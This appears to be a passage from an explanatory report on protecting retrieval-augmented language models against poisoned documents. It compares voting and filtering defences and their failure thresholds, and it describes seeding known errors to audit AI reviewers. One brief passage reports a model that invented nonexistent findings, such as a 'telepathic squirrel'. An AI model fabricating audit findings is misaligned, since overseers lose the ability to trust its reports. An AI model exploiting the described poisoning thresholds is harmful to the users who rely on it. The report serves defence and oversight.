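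For multiple-choice questions, the system picks the answer with the most votes. If one answer leads by more than *k* votes among the clean documents, *k* corrupt documents can't change the result. Suppose 5 of the 40 reports are corrupt and the 35 clean ones split 22 to 13. The corrupt reports can raise the losing answer to 18 votes at most, so the result stands. If the clean reports split 19 to 16, the corrupt ones could reverse it.

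Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "Mount Everest" should be the same vote. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords, counts how many answers contain each one, and has the model write a final answer from the common ones. With one corrupt passage in ten, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee correct answers to 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer questions, whatever the corrupt passage contained. Actual accuracy was higher under the attacks they tried. With five corrupt passages in ten, the guarantee disappeared. The system took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an ordinary one.

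Shen and colleagues lose less information when they combine the answers. Their software looks for contradictions between the separate answers and finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't conflict, preferring higher-ranked documents in a tie. The model then reads that set together. The difference is clearest in longer writing, as in this test with GPT-4o-mini, where a judge model scored short biographies out of 100:

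| System | No attack | Attack in first document | Attack in tenth document |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents together | 81 | 66 | 10 |
| RobustRAG | 61 | 60 | 61 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 80 | 78 | 79 |

The guarantee for ReliabilityRAG depends on more conditions. If the contradiction detector makes no errors and fewer than half of the documents are corrupt, the method keeps all the clean documents and no others. With an imperfect detector, the proof allows at most a fifth to be corrupt and holds only for large sets of documents. It also requires a low error rate. With 32 clean reports out of 40, the detector must wrongly flag a contradiction between two clean answers less than 1.6% of the time. The detector used in the experiments was 91% accurate on a standard test, although the other 9% includes other kinds of error.

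All these designs have trouble with questions that need several documents together. One report might describe a liver failure in patient 212 of a trial, while another shows that patient 212 took the drug. A model reading only one of them couldn't connect the drug to the liver failure. In their experiments, Shen and colleagues discarded documents from which the model answered "I don't know", so both reports could be lost before the final step. Xiang and colleagues left such questions to future work and suggested splitting them into simpler ones. HODOR, the defence against dispersed poisoning, also lost accuracy on questions that need several documents.

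Reading documents in small groups helps, but it weakens the guarantee. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) forms every possible group of a set size and relies on more than half of them containing no corrupt documents. With 40 reports, this condition holds with up to 11 corrupt reports if each group has two reports, 8 if each has three, and only 4 if each has five. The paper's theorem limits how far corrupt reports can shift the combined numerical representation of the text, but it does not guarantee a true answer.

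In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) keep documents that have similar effects on a second model's internal activations and discard the outliers. They prove that this removes every poisoned document if fewer than half are poisoned and the poisoned ones are measurably different from the rest, but acknowledge that not every false document will differ in this way.

Majority voting is also bad at catching rare harm. If one report describes liver failure and 39 don't mention it, a vote would discard the report that matters most, and a filter for outliers might do the same. For the drug review, it would be safer to check each report separately for serious harm and send every flagged report to the officer. A single false report could then raise an alarm, but it could not stop a true report from reaching the officer.

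### Planting known errors

In a seeded test, the overseer adds known errors or contrary evidence to a copy of the data and counts how many the system flags. The officer might add 30 invented reports of liver failure to a copy of the store, some miscoded as "minor", and run the usual review. If the system flags all 30, the officer can be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than 10% of similar reports. If it misses any, the officer could check the log to see whether they never reached the model or reached it but didn't affect its output.

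The test has to resemble normal use. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted typing errors, reversed statements and absurd sentences in academic papers. Gemini 3.0 Pro found 50% of them when it read one paper at a time and 60% in small batches, but only 2.8% in large batches. It also reported absurdities that weren't in any of the papers, including a "telepathic squirrel", so the officer should count false alarms as well as misses. The test's instructions matter too. *RAGStress* (2026) uses a prompt that doesn't ask models to flag inconsistencies, to measure what they do by default.

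Some errors are much easier to detect than others. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), researchers planted seven errors in separate copies of a project and had AI graders mark each copy. Only fabricated data lowered the mark substantially. The original scored 95%, and a copy that presented an association as cause and effect scored 93%. An error's position can also matter. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) found that models were worst at finding errors in the middle of financial documents.

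Whoever chooses the planted errors in a test has a lot of control over the result. *FLAWS* (2025), a test of error detection in scientific papers, filters out planted errors that a model would find easily, so the same system will have a lower detection rate on it than on a test that keeps them.

Good results on planted errors may not carry over to real ones. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) describes a model, trained to find mistakes in translated manuals for farm machinery, that detected 93% to 98% of planted word-level errors. That detection rate did not predict how often its alerts on real translations would be right, at least in Finnish. A planted error often contradicts the text around it, because someone has changed one sentence and left the rest. But when a doctor wrongly blames alcohol for a liver failure, the whole report may be consistent with the mistake. A model may also detect that someone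 has tampered with the text. The largest Qwen model that Abbas and colleagues tested repeated the altered fact but objected to the source in 26% of records.

This matters if the officer wants to estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose the system reports 15 of 20 planted errors and 6 real ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, there were about 8 real errors and the system missed 2. If real errors are only half as easy to find, there were about 16 and it missed 10. The officer could make the test more realistic by planting old mistakes that have since been corrected, such as wrong severity codes preserved in earlier versions of the reports. These would still leave out kinds of error nobody has noticed.
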